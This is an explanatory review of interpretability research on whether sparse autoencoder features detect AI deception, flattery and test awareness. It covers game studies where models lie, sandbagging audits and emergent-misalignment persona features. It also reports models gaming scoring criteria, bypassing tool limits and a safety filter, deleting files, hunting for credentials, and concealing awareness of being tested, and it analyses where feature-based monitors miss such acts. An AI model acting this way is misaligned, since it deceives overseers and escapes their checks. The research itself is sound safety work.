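Templeton and colleagues give several possible reasons for weak activations. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. Interference from overlapping directions, a flawed dictionary or a slightly wrong description of the feature could also explain them. They found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without greatly increasing the reconstruction error, so some of the weak activations in a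 frequency count probably matter little to the reconstruction.

The best threshold depends on the purpose. The critique considers shutting down an AI whenever its code-error feature activates. A low threshold would constantly shut it down when there was no error, while a high one would miss some real errors. Publishing the frequency at several thresholds would be more useful than publishing a single frequency, which hides this trade-off.

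How often a feature activates also depends on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the feature promoting "lie" and "lying" is active almost twice as often at layer 3 as at layer 2. Each layer has its own SAE, so part of the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the model.

Comparing web text with chat is more important for safety, but the published figures are poorly suited to it. The deception features in the table are active on 0.459% of The Pile and 0.135% of chat. This difference cannot be attributed to the text alone, because the model, layer, dictionary size and type of autoencoder also differ. A fair comparison would use the same feature on both kinds of text.

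Some features likely activate at very different rates in web text and in conversation. Templeton and colleagues found several that activate across many different prompts in the format Claude uses for conversations. In web text, one of these features responds to dialogue and the idea of an assistant. A feature like that might be rare on the web but active in almost every conversation with Claude.

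The chat figures are averages over text that Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 processed but did not write. The text comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and earlier chatbots, and for Gemma 3 also from a second dataset, oasst1. The averages therefore don't measure how the models behave in their own conversations. Testing whether a feature activates when a model itself deceives someone requires separate experiments.

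### Counting by turn instead of by token

People usually care whether something happened in a reply, not on how many tokens. If activations were spread at random, a feature active on a share *p* of tokens would activate at least once in a reply of *n* tokens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If activations were independent across tokens, the 9B secrecy feature would activate at least once in 75% of 500-token replies, the Gemma 3 deception feature in 49%, and the "will not lie" feature in 7%. Real activations cluster, so the true shares are probably lower. Still, a feature can activate in a large fraction of replies even if it is inactive on more than 99% of tokens.

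Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on whole turns. To reduce the amount of material to read, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the residual stream over all tokens in each human or assistant turn and trained the autoencoder to reconstruct that average. For a 300-token turn, an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 100 produces 30,000 feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words, while a turn-averaged SAE with the same L0 produces 100.

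The researchers trained the ordinary and turn-averaged SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, using the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned arithmetic, digits and numbering systems, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

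Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tried to pick out a turn from a set of ten using only the turn's features. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, because ordinary features often reveal specific words. When it judged which features described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

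Frequencies from the two kinds of SAE have different units. A turn-averaged feature with a frequency of 1% is active on 1 turn in 100, which could be far more or far less common than 1 token in 100. Averaging could also hide brief events. If a model conceals something in 3 tokens of a 600-token reply, those tokens make up 0.5% of the average, and a concealment feature might not activate. This should be much less of a problem for behavior that runs through a whole reply, such as constant flattery.

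### Features that are almost always active

Some features activate on so much text that their frequency reveals little about any particular concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a family of "hyperactive" features that activate on over 90% of tokens and have no clear meaning.

It also found features that respond very strongly to the marker at the start of every text. One of these has a label about money and another has a label about weight loss. If a frequency count included that marker and used passages of 128 tokens, a feature active only on the marker would have a frequency of 0.78%, higher than that of any feature in the table above.

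Dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, seem to come from the model's own activity rather than from a fault in SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tested this on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers removed all the directions covered by dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed an equal number of directions belonging to other features, an SAE trained on the remainder still learned dense features.

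Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Activation strengths in an SAE cannot be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others raise or lower the scores of words starting with a certain letter. One of these, for "R", is active on 16% of tokens.

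The most troublesome features for safety work appear to change meaning with context. In one text, a pair of features seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Someone who saw such a feature only in articles about fraud could easily label it "fraud" and then be alarmed by how often it activates.

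### Features that are almost never active

Early SAEs often had large groups of features that activated extremely rarely. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features for a small one-layer model. About 60% of these features were active on fewer than 1 token in 10,000, and they formed a distinct cluster. In the main dictionary from Bricken and colleagues' study, only 7% of features were in such a cluster, and another 4% were dead.

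Nearly all of these features had the same encoder pattern, and on one input 95% of them were active at once, so they did not represent thousands of rare concepts. The author couldn't find a meaning for the shared pattern. Removing these features lowered reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%.

One commenter suggested that the features were still dying. Training changes a feature's encoder pattern only when the feature activates, so a feature dies more slowly as it becomes rarer. The author found this persuasive, and it would explain why the features had so little effect. However, if the explanation were right, the features should have kept getting rarer, and many became more frequent late in training. A second autoencoder trained from a different random start also learned the same pattern, which suggests that the pattern reflects something about the model. When the author trained another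 autoencoder that could not use this pattern, a new cluster of features formed around a different pattern.

A very low activation frequency can therefore be an artifact of training, unrelated to how rare a concept is. No single cut-off separates the two cases in every dictionary. In this small dictionary, the suspicious cluster extended up to a frequency of 1 in 10,000, but in Anthropic's 34M dictionary that frequency would be about four times the average.

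## Do the features activate when a model actually deceives or flatters?

Some features activate when a model deceives or otherwise misbehaves, but they are often not the ones labeled as deception. In a small 2025 experiment, most features with that label stayed inactive while a model lied to win a game. Other researchers have found features that activate during cheating, rule-breaking and malicious advice, and several of these have labels about sarcasm, fake content or guilt. There is much less evidence on flattery.

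### Specificity and sensitivity

A feature that activated only on the words "I lied to you" would have high specificity for deception, because deception would usually be present when it activated. But its sensitivity would be very low, because it would stay inactive during most lies.

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, since researchers only need to read text that activates the feature. To measure sensitivity, they need examples of the concept collected without using the feature. If the concept is rare and no software can recognize it, a person or a model must judge many passages to find enough examples. Asking a model to write the examples is quicker, but the model may leave out some of the ways the concept occurs in real text.

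In July 2024, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate text for its relevance to four concepts from "Scaling Monosemanticity". For each concept, Claude scored 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10. These snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. For the other three concepts (brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions), the researchers checked whether the matching feature activated on any token in each of the most relevant snippets.

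In most cases the feature did not activate. The brain-science feature, for example, was inactive throughout a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibers from growing through a scar, which Claude had given a 10. The test was generous, since a single active token anywhere in the passage counted as a success.

Other features covered some of the gaps. One was active near the word "brain" where the brain-science feature often wasn't, and a feature for the history of tourist attractions activated on every snippet rated 9 or higher for that concept. But the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining interpretable features. They concluded that one feature's sensitivity does not show how well the whole SAE captures a concept. They did not test any safety-relevant features, and there is little reason to expect those to do better.

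Deception is even harder to test, because text alone often doesn't show whether a false statement is a lie. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others and gain an advantage. A model that gets a date wrong by mistake is not lying, while one that changes the subject to avoid suspicion may be deceiving people without saying anything false. Games are useful for testing deception because the researchers know each player's secret role.

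### Lying to win Secret Agenda

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. The prompt gives the model an invented transcript of five rounds and part of a sixth. The model plays the Fascist Leader and wins immediately if the others elect it president. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and a new president can pardon any offense. Two players demand to know whether the model is a Liberal or a Fascist, and it must then give a speech.

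All 38 models tested lied at least once, including models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Some models lied much less than others. Grok 3, for example, lied in two of ten games. The rates are uncertain because each model played only 2 to 30 times. In a version of the game with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted to being on the Liars' side.

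The researchers could examine features in only a few models, because doing so requires an SAE. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Goodfire's SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For all the other models, they measured only behavior.

The team searched the automatic labels in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation", then checked whether the matching features activated when Gemma lied. Only feature 5665, labeled as secrecy in interactions, did so reliably. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples.

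DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many lies they examined or on what share of them each feature activated, so readers can't calculate the features' sensitivity from their result. An appendix describes two of the mostly inactive features as "consistently flagged", although the phrase may refer to the keyword search.

The same features mostly did not activate on examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used inside information and hid this from its managers. Gemma was only reading lies that GPT-4 had written, so this result does not show whether the features activate when Gemma itself deceives.

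### Steering over 100 features

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. They used a version of the game with snails and slugs, to avoid political associations, and adjusted more than 100 features by hand on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). The model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, whichever deception-labeled feature they suppressed. It lied whether the feature for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. By contrast, suppressing a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas.

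The researchers found three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the model's writing became badly incoherent.
- Maximizing a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies.
- Maximizing a feature for people falling for deception or trickery made the model lie in response to prompts that did not otherwise lead to lies.

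The failure to stop the lies is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a feature is already inactive while the model lies, suppressing it should change little. If several features contribute to the lie, the others may be enough to produce it when the researchers suppress one. The researchers also suggest that lying might be so closely tied to playing the game that removing it would break the model's play.

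The team had no budget for computing power and relied on personal subscriptions and free credits. They also lost the records of some trials when a hosting service closed. They call the findings preliminary.

The prompt is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. It begins by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the model is following instructions when it bluffs. If the model represents bluffing as playing the game well, as it might, a betrayal feature could reasonably stay inactive. It would be more worrying if the features also stayed inactive while a model misled its own user.

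The researchers chose features by their automatic labels, many of which are unreliable. The experiment therefore shows that searching labels for "deception" is a poor way to find a lie detector, at least in this game, but the dictionary may still contain a feature that would work.

### Comparing activations without labels

In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for differences across all of an SAE's features without relying on labels. They wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted Llama 70B's responses into three groups: "engagement" if the model made the trade, "helpful" if it found the trade but didn't make it, and "refusal" for everything else. Most responses were refusals.

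For each feature, they calculated the difference

$$\big|\,\text{mean activation}_{\text{engagement}} - \text{mean activation}_{\text{refusal}}\,\big|$$

and ranked the features by it. They also plotted each response's feature activations as a point on a two-dimensional map, using a method that places similar responses close together. Engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters with both of the SAEs they tried, which had about 65,000 features each.

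This approach avoids the labeling problem, but it did not test for lying, because a model can make an illegal trade without deceiving anyone. In the smaller model's SAE, the features that best separated the groups concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Features like these would probably distinguish responses that place an order from those that decline to, whether or not the order was legal.

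With 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features will also differ between the groups by chance. The researchers report no test of the top features on new prompts. A better experiment would search all the features for ones that separate lies from honest answers to the same question, then test those features on new questions.

### Impostors and crewmates

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used separate data to choose and test features. To choose them, they gave the model questions from a test of factual knowledge and told it to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. They picked Goodfire features whose activation differed most between the two conditions, then tested them on games of Among Us, in which five crewmates try to finish tasks on a spaceship while two impostors secretly kill them and lie about it in meetings.

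The measure for each feature is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen example from the other. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the feature separates the groups in the opposite direction from expected.

| Automatic label (some shortened) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
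| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining its inability to deceive | 0.526 |
| Four features for honesty, humility or factual information | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Two of the ten features worked well, and the better one has a label about honesty. A feature that never activated in any game would score exactly 0.500, which may explain the four identical results. The label of the lowest-scoring feature makes it sound ideal for detecting lies, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may activate when someone is analyzing deception rather than committing it.

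These scores measure how well a feature separates impostors from crewmates, not lies from true statements. Most actions in the game are not speech, and impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. The prompt also tells each player its role, and an impostor's prompt explains how to kill people and avoid suspicion. A feature could score highly by responding to those instructions, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

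*Telling FIBS* (2026) shows how to separate lying from the speaker's role. It labels each statement in a set of Among Us games by the speaker's role and by whether the statement is false given what the speaker knows. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had models replay some of the crewmates' turns with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood. The study uses these examples to test linear probes, which are classifiers trained on labeled activations, but the same examples could be used to test SAE features. When an impostor tells the truth, the honesty feature should activate as it does for a truthful crewmate if it tracks lying, or as it does for a lying impostor if it tracks the role.

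Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also failed to make Llama 3.3 70B more honest by steering. Small changes didn't affect the impostors' behavior, and with larger ones they started to hallucinate. The two game studies had different results on whether deception features activate, but they tested this with different SAEs and games.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied sandbagging, a form of deception in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. It reports that features for programming errors, hedging and refusal tended to appear more often among the most active features of two sandbagging models than among those of the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The features' labels might have made an auditor suspicious. However, the researchers did not test whether the features caused the poor performance, and they disagreed about how much SAEs would have helped the team trying to identify the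 sandbagging models.

### Features for a malicious character

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) shows the clearest link between a feature and misbehavior. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in unrelated areas. For instance, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it responded to a user who needed money with advice to rob a bank.

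The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the harmful training and ranked features by how much their average activation rose. Then they steered the top 1,000 and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They selected these ten without using labels and worked out what they represented afterward.

None of the ten features is mainly about deception. The most powerful, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by increase in activation. It responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. Most of the other features involve sarcasm, satire or fiction.

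The feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those the researchers examined. In two cases it revealed a problem that the main test had missed:

- When 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or incorrect health advice, the feature's activation rose substantially although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only at higher proportions, 25% for health advice and 75% for code.
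- The feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

The second case is especially relevant to deception because a feature researchers found through malicious advice was also more active in a model that had become more deceptive. But the comparison is between average activations in whole models, so it doesn't show whether the feature activates on a particular lie or how often it activates in honest replies.

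Wang and colleagues describe their problem as relatively easy because they already knew the models misbehaved, had prompts that brought out the behavior, and could compare each model with a slightly earlier version.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes in four open models. Harmful training increased the activation of features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models close to normal. Features related to deception can therefore respond to changes in a model's behavior, though those in the Secret Agenda game mostly did not.

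### Suspecting a test

Developers have begun to use SAEs on their own models before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, such as blackmail or deleting evidence. Several features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activation rose most. The main one, for "fake or suspicious content", normally responds to false statements and invented terms.

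The researchers thought these features might reflect a suspicion that the scenario was a test. On 100 such prompts, the final model voiced this suspicion more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. They then steered it away from ten suspicion-related features and four directions built from pairs of prompts, one at a time. Each change made the model voice suspicion less often, and some made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of cases. Steering with ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehavior.

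Suppressing suspicion led to misconduct in a few percent of scenarios about sabotaging research and in none about financial crime. The features predicted natural behavior poorly. Anthropic had an earlier version of the model, which sometimes misbehaved without steering, answer each of the 100 prompts ten times. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behavior from bad only slightly better than chance.

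The first four features Anthropic identified have labels about fake content, fiction, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. None of the labels is about tests, so a search for "evaluation" could have missed all four.

### Concealment and rule-breaking

In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had monitored SAE features at scale during training, including features for deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being tested. The researchers recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

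Before that review, the researchers removed groups in which a feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, for instance because the model was reading about the concept or writing a story about it. The remaining cases included these:

- A "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched a computer's files for the criteria that would determine its score.
- Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security activated while it found a way around the limits on its tools.
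- A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing activated while it emptied files that it had no tool to delete.

The case closest to concealment comes from the same card's separate investigation of transcripts in which the model took destructive or overeager actions. A safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it later. As it wrote the comment, several features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation activated, although the text mentioned none of these things. This is better evidence than a feature's response to a spy novel, where words about secrecy could activate the feature.

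Even so, the activations did not show what the model was trying to do. Another tool, which turns activations into written descriptions, suggested that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

Anthropic found the three listed cases by looking for strong activations, so these cases can't show how much misconduct the features missed. The permission-setting case came from transcripts that contained misbehavior, and such transcripts could in principle reveal misses. Anthropic reports that features indicating some awareness that an action was unsafe or against the rules were often active in such transcripts, but it doesn't say how often, so there is still no figure for sensitivity.

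Steering these features also had surprising effects. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model search less, often because it now refused the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then used ordinary methods instead. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both a risky action and disapproval of it. If deception features work similarly, an experiment that strengthens them and counts lies could easily give a confusing result.

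The website Failure First highlights another finding from the card. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5 similarly reports that the model doesn't always voice its awareness of being evaluated, and that interpretability analyses indicate it knows when its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. These findings aren't evidence about SAE features alone, since Anthropic also uses other tools.

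### Flattery

The Sonnet 4.5 system card gives indirect evidence about features and sycophancy. Behavioral tests showed that the model became less sycophantic during training. On the card's sycophancy test, the feature whose activation rose most was for explanatory and technical language, and the feature with the fourth-largest rise was for encyclopedic information. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain facts instead of reliably agreeing with users.

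However, the feature with the second-largest increase was for "helpful, accommodating assistant responses", which might suggest the opposite from its label alone. None of the ten features with the largest increases concerned praise. A flattery feature would more likely be among the decreases, but the decreases Anthropic describes come from other tests.

None of this shows whether the sycophantic-praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activates when the model flatters someone without being steered. Researchers could test this by comparing the feature's activity on flattering and candid replies to the same mediocre poem. They would also need sincere praise for a good poem, because a feature that activates equally on both kinds of praise would be a poor detector of sycophancy.

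### Three reasons for silence

A feature labeled as deception might stay inactive during a lie because the label is wrong. The Llama Scope feature that seems to respond to the start of names like "Lieberman" is probably an example. Researchers can check a label by testing it on new text, including passages that contain words related to deception but don't involve it. If the label fails, the feature's inactivity isn't evidence about whether the model is deceiving.

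The label might instead be accurate only for text about deception, such as stories, news reports and discussions, and the feature might stay inactive when the model itself deceives someone. A liar usually avoids words about lying, and the lie "I am a Liberal" reads like an honest statement. The reverse Among Us result fits this explanation, as does the fact that Anthropic had to remove transcripts in which Mythos Preview was only reading or writing about a concept. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the feature's activity when a model lies, when it truthfully says the same thing, and when it discusses someone else's lie.

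Finally, the dictionary may have no single feature for deceiving, even if the model represents the lie. Narrower features can also take over cases that a general deception feature would otherwise cover. To support this explanation, researchers would have to search the whole dictionary, including unlabeled features, and find no feature or small group of features that separates new lies from honest statements. If a linear probe then separated them using the same activations, it would show that the information was there and the dictionary had missed it.

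DeLeeuw and colleagues' results are compatible with all three explanations. The persona study suggests a fourth explanation for some cases, that a useful feature exists but has a label nobody would think to search for.

### How many alarms would be correct?

Like the secrecy feature in the earlier hypothetical example, a feature that does respond to deception could be wrong almost every time it activates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is active in 60% of deceptive turns and 1% of honest ones, and that a model deceives someone in 1 turn in 10,000. A million turns would then look like this:

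| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive turns | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest turns | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,059 | 989,941 | 1,000,000 |

If each turn with an active feature counts as an alarm, only 60 of 10,059 alarms are correct, or about 0.6%. In general, if *s* is the feature's sensitivity, *a* is the share of honest turns on which it activates, and *b* is the share of turns that are deceptive, then

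$$\text{share of correct alarms} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + a\,(1-b)}$$

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, since still only about 1% of alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half the alarms to be correct at the original sensitivity, the feature could activate on only about 1 in 17,000 honest turns. A 1% false-alarm rate is realistic for a system like the one Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, because a top-1% cut-off flags about 1 in 100 ordinary transcripts for each feature.

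In Among Us, where two of the seven players are impostors, 96% of the same feature's alarms would be correct if all players took equally many turns and every impostor turn were deceptive. A high share of correct alarms in a game therefore doesn't imply a high share where deception is rare. AUROC doesn't show this difference, because it doesn't depend on how common deception is. Treated as an on-off signal, the invented feature would have an AUROC of about 0.80, lower than the two best features in the Among Us study.

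Such a feature could still help people decide which turns to read. If they read only the flagged turns, they would read about 1% of all turns and find 60% of the deceptive ones. An inactive feature would be less informative, lowering the chance that a turn is deceptive only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 25,000.

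## Do safety-relevant features appear only in large dictionaries?

No, they also appear in smaller ones. The smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet has features for sycophantic praise, secrecy, betrayal and internal conflict, and much smaller dictionaries for open models have features for secrecy and deception. Some more specific features, such as the one for treacherous turns, are known only from the 34M dictionary. It is unclear whether the smaller dictionaries lack them or whether nobody looked for them.

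If larger dictionaries reliably contain features that smaller ones lack, training a larger dictionary is an obvious remedy when no deception feature activates during a lie.

### Counting features by dictionary

Of the eight features most relevant to deception, flattery and power-seeking, four come from the 1M dictionary (sycophantic praise, secrecy, internal conflict and honesty) and four from the 34M dictionary (manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time and self-improving AI). The appendix of 90 features that Templeton and colleagues published is less evenly split.

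| Category | Features | From 1M | From 34M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Power-seeking | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Software exploits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Politics | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dangerous or criminal behavior | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Weapons of mass destruction and catastrophes | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Deception and social manipulation | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Bias and misinformation | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| Dangers of AI | 11 | 0 | 11 |
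| Toxicity, hate and abuse | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Representations of self | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **90** | **22** | **68** |

In the table, features about human scheming seem to appear in a small dictionary, while features about AI seem to need a large one. This would make sense if people write about betrayal more often than about dangerous AI, because rarer concepts tend to need larger dictionaries.

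However, the category headings are too loose to support much of a conclusion. The five features listed under power-seeking in the 1M dictionary include one for mentions of harm and abuse and another for traps or surprise attacks. A third, for betrayal and double-crossing, could equally be listed under deception.

### Why the counts don't show when a feature first appears

None of the 90 features comes from the 4M dictionary, although about 2.7 million of its features are alive. Elsewhere in the paper, Templeton and colleagues show features from it for Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart and Albert Einstein. The smaller and larger dictionaries have features for terrorism and biological weapons, so it would be very strange if this one had none. More likely, the researchers didn't search it for safety-relevant features, or didn't list what they found.

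The other searches in "Scaling Monosemanticity" also seem to have used one dictionary at a time. All five features it reports for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" come from the 34M dictionary, and all twelve it reports for questions to Claude about itself come from the 1M dictionary. If the safety searches worked the same way, a feature's prefix mainly shows which dictionary the researchers searched.

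A zero in the table doesn't mean the 1M dictionary has no features on the subject. The questions about Claude turned up a 1M feature for AI escaping human control, which would fit well under "dangers of AI", where the appendix lists only 34M features. The 1M dictionary also has a feature for ghosts and souls, and the appendix lists a 34M feature for ghosts under "representations of self".

A safety-relevant feature with a 34M prefix comes from the 34M dictionary, but the 1M dictionary may also have an equivalent. The researchers do not say whether each of these features has one.

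### Broad and narrow versions

Several subjects appear in both dictionaries. The table pairs features by their descriptions alone.

| Subject | 1M dictionary | 34M dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | Betrayal, double-crossing and friends turning on each other | Treacherous turns: people exposing their true goals after a triggering event |
| World domination | Villainous plots to take over the world | Global hegemony and desire for supreme power |
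| Hidden danger | Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | Getting close to someone for an ulterior motive |
| Biological weapons | Biological weapons and warfare in general | Engineering viruses to spread more easily or do more harm |
| Drugs and weapons | Making weapons or drugs | Chemicals used in the illegal manufacture of drugs and explosives |
| Dangerous AI | Self-aware AI escaping human control | AI pursuing an instrumental goal with disregard for human values |

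In most rows, the 34M feature covers a special case of the 1M feature. For example, a treacherous turn is a betrayal delayed until a trigger occurs. The 34M dictionary also has features for smallpox and the computer game Universal Paperclips, which are so specific that a smaller dictionary might well have no features for them.

But the world-domination row doesn't fit this pattern, because a desire for supreme power is at least as broad as a villain's plot. The 34M dictionary also has general features, including one for people fooling, tricking or deceiving others, so it isn't simply a more detailed version of the 1M dictionary.

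### San Francisco and earthquakes

Templeton and colleagues compared the three dictionaries in a few small regions, including the one around the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and found that a larger dictionary had two effects there.

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a single feature from a smaller one. For example, the 1M dictionary has one "San Francisco" feature. The 4M dictionary has two features in its place and the 34M dictionary has eleven, all with similar directions and related meanings.

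New features also appeared in the larger dictionaries. The 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in this region of the 1M dictionary. Even the closest 1M features seem unrelated to earthquakes.

The difference would matter to anyone using the 1M dictionary to monitor Claude. If larger dictionaries split treacherous turns off from a broader betrayal feature, as they split San Francisco into finer features, the 1M betrayal feature probably already activates on treacherous turns, and the 1M dictionary lacks only detail. If treacherous turns are a new concept in the larger dictionaries, as earthquakes are, the 1M dictionary may have no feature that responds to them specifically.

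Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, interpret the San Francisco example differently. They suggest that nearby features in the 34M dictionary, such as those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, each combine a shared San Francisco direction with something specific to the place, which would explain why their directions are similar. On this view, Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong, and a large enough dictionary with a weaker penalty would have one feature for the city and separate features for its landmarks.

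Their evidence comes from features for the first letters of words. The features for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in a dictionary of 131,072, where their directions were almost perpendicular. But the larger SAE could also use twice as many features per input, so dictionary size may not be the only cause. The researchers studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, and have not tested the idea on Claude.

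### New features and refinements of old ones

The most systematic comparison of dictionary sizes used a much smaller model, OpenAI's early GPT-2 Small. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on this model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If a feature lowered the error, it supplied information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it raised the error, the smaller dictionary already had something similar, and the reconstruction now included the same information twice.

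Adding a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one tended to reduce the smaller dictionary's error if the feature's cosine similarity to every feature already there was below 0.7. The researchers therefore treated features below that value as new and the rest as versions of old ones. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43%) were new compared with the dictionary of 768. Adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

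One of the new features responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 22% higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's error is 13% higher.

Chance differences between training runs probably explain only a small part of the 43%. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart.

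The remaining 879 features in the larger dictionary resemble features in the smaller one. Some are narrower versions, as in the San Francisco example, but others resemble several of the smaller dictionary's features at once. The researchers explain this with colored shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colors and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one. The sparsity penalty favors the second arrangement, although the combined features add no information.

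They looked for such combinations in real dictionaries by training another SAE on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features. It broke down the direction of an Albert Einstein feature into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini, given only descriptions of a feature's parts, picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully account for what the features contain.

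The treacherous-turns feature could be a combination of this kind, perhaps of betrayal and waiting for the right moment. The 1M dictionary might then represent treacherous turns using several features at once, and a search for a single feature would miss this.

The GPT-2 proportions may not apply to Claude, since the largest dictionary in the study was about 340 times smaller than Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features. Leask and colleagues found similar effects in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, but those had only 16,384 and 32,768 features.

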